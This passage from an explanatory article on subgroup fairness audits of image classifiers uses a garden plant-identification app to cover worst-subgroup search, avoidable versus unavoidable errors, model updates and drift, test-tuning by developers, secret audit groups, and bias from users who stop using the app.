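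Accidental cases seem to be common. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up study in which models trained with standard fairness methods often met the requirement for each trait alone but violated it for combinations of traits.

Kearns and colleagues propose searching for the worst combination by treating the audit as a prediction problem. They compare rates of positive decisions or false alarms, but the same idea works for accuracy:

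1. Give each test photo a 1 if the classifier is right and a 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the overall accuracy. At 0.92, a right answer becomes +0.08 and a wrong one −0.92.
2. Fit a simple model, such as a linear regression, that predicts this number from the recorded traits.
3. Put all photos with a negative prediction into one group.
4. Multiply the group's share of the photos by the difference between its accuracy and the overall accuracy, and compare the result with a tolerance.

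If the garden has recorded which device took each photo, the search finds the loaned handhelds and gives 0.10 × (0.92 − 0.60) = 0.032. To check a minimum accuracy, the tester should instead use the group's own accuracy of 0.60.

The number of photos this search needs grows much more slowly than the number of trait combinations. With d yes-or-no traits there are 2^d combinations, but estimating all the step 4 results to within ε takes only on the order of d / ε² photos. Going from 10 traits to 20 doubles the photos needed, while the number of combinations rises from about a thousand to about a million. That many photos isn't enough to judge each combination separately, because a step 4 result can be close even when the measured accuracy for a small group is far off.

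Computing time is the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no method can always find such a group in reasonable time, even if simple rules define the groups. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that the problem remains hard when each group is defined by a weighted sum of traits and the traits follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this result to a narrower class of rules, but notes much progress for lists of groups short enough to check one by one.

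The garden's four sections, three types of device and four times of day give only 48 full combinations, or 100 groups if the tester also counts those that ignore one or more traits. A computer can check all 100 in an instant, so the main limit is the number of photos.

For longer lists, a search using ordinary regression often works. Kearns and colleagues used one on 18 mostly race-related measures for 1,994 US communities while training a model to predict high crime rates. The search found groups the model treated unfairly, and the training then corrected for them. The model's error rate rose from 12% with the loosest fairness limit to 21% with the strictest, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. Anyone can check a badly served group once a search has found it, but such groups may still exist when a search finds none.

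### What equal and unequal results mean

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct results. Even the best possible model can be more accurate for some groups than for others, and Pfohl and colleagues stress that unlimited representative data wouldn't change this. Here is how such a gap could arise in three other parts of the garden.

| Section | Accuracy | Best possible accuracy | Avoidable errors per 100 photos |
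| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herb beds | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pond | 0.90 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Orchard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

In the herb beds, a fifth of the photos show one of two equally common species that look identical in a picture, so a classifier can only guess between them. These unavoidable errors explain the 9-point accuracy gap between the orchard and the herb beds. The pond has the same accuracy as the herb beds, but visitors there get nine avoidable errors in every hundred photos.

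A tester doesn't know the best possible accuracy. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighted comparisons, such as the standardised accuracy used earlier to remove the effect of class mix, can't always show whether a model is badly trained or the task is difficult. Retraining the model with the group as an extra input is a useful check. If accuracy improves for a group, the original model was making avoidable errors there.

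On US census data, adding race or ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group, but improved income predictions much less. If adding this information doesn't improve accuracy for a group, the errors could still be avoidable, because the training data may contain too few good examples from that group.

Wrong labels can make results look equal when they aren't. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 100 patients have a disease, but its records list only 10 of them because the others never had a follow-up scan. A classifier trained on these records identifies only those 10. Its measured accuracy is 1.00, but its true accuracy is 0.90 and it misses half of the ill patients. A larger sample of the same records wouldn't reveal this. To detect the error, the clinic would need a more reliable diagnosis for at least some of the patients recorded as healthy.

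### When the model or its users change

A pass applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested. Suppose an update raises accuracy to 0.97 in the rose garden and 0.95 in the meadow, but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85 in the woodland. Overall accuracy rises from 0.924 to about 0.933, so the update looks like an improvement even though the classifier now fails the test in the woodland.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask whether one audit can also cover later versions of a model. The owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would keep the audited result the same. The auditor has to find one such model in a "weak" audit and all of them in a "strong" audit. They say an earlier method required updated models to keep the same answers on the audit's test cases, which in effect prevented the owner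 from changing the model at all.

Their main results concern statistical parity, which compares how often two groups get a positive decision. For a finite list of possible models, a weak audit needs on the order of

(18 / ε²) × log(8M / δ)

examples, where M is the number of models, ε the tolerated error and δ the chance of failure. With 1,000 models and both ε and δ at 0.05, that is roughly 86,000. They also prove that neither kind of audit is possible if the class of models is flexible enough to fit any pattern in arbitrarily large data sets. Their experiments used tabular data about defendants and students, not images.

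The garden doesn't need such a guarantee, because it can run every update on the test photos it has already labelled with almost no extra work. But if developers also use the scores to choose between updates, the garden should add new photos regularly. Ajarra and Basu's approach is more relevant to outside audits, which can take months.

A passing result can also become outdated even if the classifier isn't updated. If the share of photos from loaned handhelds rises from 10% to 30%, the section's accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.85. It drops below the floor once the share passes about 16%. Software that detects unfamiliar images might miss this change because the test already included handheld photos. Li and colleagues cite research on medical images in which this kind of detection missed harmful changes in the mix of patients.

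Accuracy drops on later satellite images in the FMoW benchmark. This is some evidence of change over time, but it can't show how quickly a particular product will get worse. To find out, the garden can track the mix of devices and sections, and label a small random sample of new photos every month. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* notes that Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers monitoring of high-risk systems after release.

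### Tuning to the test

A developer who knows the groups and the floor can work on those groups and neglect everything else. If the test covers four sections, extra training photos from those sections will help the classifier pass, whether or not it works in the new orchard. The developer may also choose borders that make passing easier, or submit one version after another until one passes. A group exactly at the floor has at most a 5% chance of passing the strict rule once. With ten versions whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40%. Real versions share many errors, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

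A group-by-group test can mislead even when the developer is honest. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out that designing such a test involves many choices, some of which affect the results. They recommend documenting the choices and the reasons for them, so that readers can see whether the developer set the group borders before the test and how many versions it tried.

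Keeping some test groups secret is a stronger safeguard. Suppose a company supplies the app to 40 gardens, and the classifier is below the floor in 8 of them. After the company submits its final version, an outside auditor draws 5 gardens at random and collects new photos there. The auditor has a 69% chance of drawing at least one of the 8 bad gardens, or 92% if the auditor draws 10 gardens. Publishing the results reveals which gardens were tested, so the next audit needs a new draw.

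An outside auditor should also choose the photos and run the classifier independently. In Ajarra and Basu's set-up, the owner supplies the examples along with the model's answers, so a dishonest owner could leave out examples that make the model look bad. The auditor could also keep a digital fingerprint of the tested file to check later that the app still uses the same version.

### People who don't appear in the photos

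The classifier's accuracy in the glasshouse is 0.70. Suppose it is 0.90 for half the visitors and 0.50 for the other half, whose lenses fog up. If four fifths of the second half give up on the app, accuracy on the remaining photos rises to 0.83. If all of them give up, it reaches 0.90 and the glasshouse passes the test. Accuracy rises only because the people the classifier served worst stop supplying photos.

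Weighting can correct for missing people only if the tester knows why they are missing. If people with older phones leave more often, and the app records the type of phone, the tester can give the remaining photos from those phones more weight. This doesn't work if people leave because they got wrong names, since those who stay got fewer wrong names with the same phones. Pfohl and colleagues warn more generally that when the data are a biased selection, both ordinary group results and their alternatives may be invalid unless the tester makes explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

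The garden could instead choose visitors at random as they arrive, ask them to use the app during their walk, and keep all their photos. This sample would include people who had given up on the app and people who had never heard of it. It would still miss people who don't visit the garden, but that matters little for a flower app. For a medical classifier, the people missed might be patients who live too far from a hospital to get an X-ray.

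Even a complete set of photos shows only where the classifier is wrong. Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness depends on how a model's use affects people, and isn't a property of the model. A classifier could have the same accuracy and make the same kinds of error at two hospitals, but at one a radiologist checks every image, while at the other staff send patients home when the classifier finds nothing. The second hospital's patients are in much more danger. To find out how much harm the errors do, both hospitals would have to record what staff did after each wrong answer and what happened to the patient.
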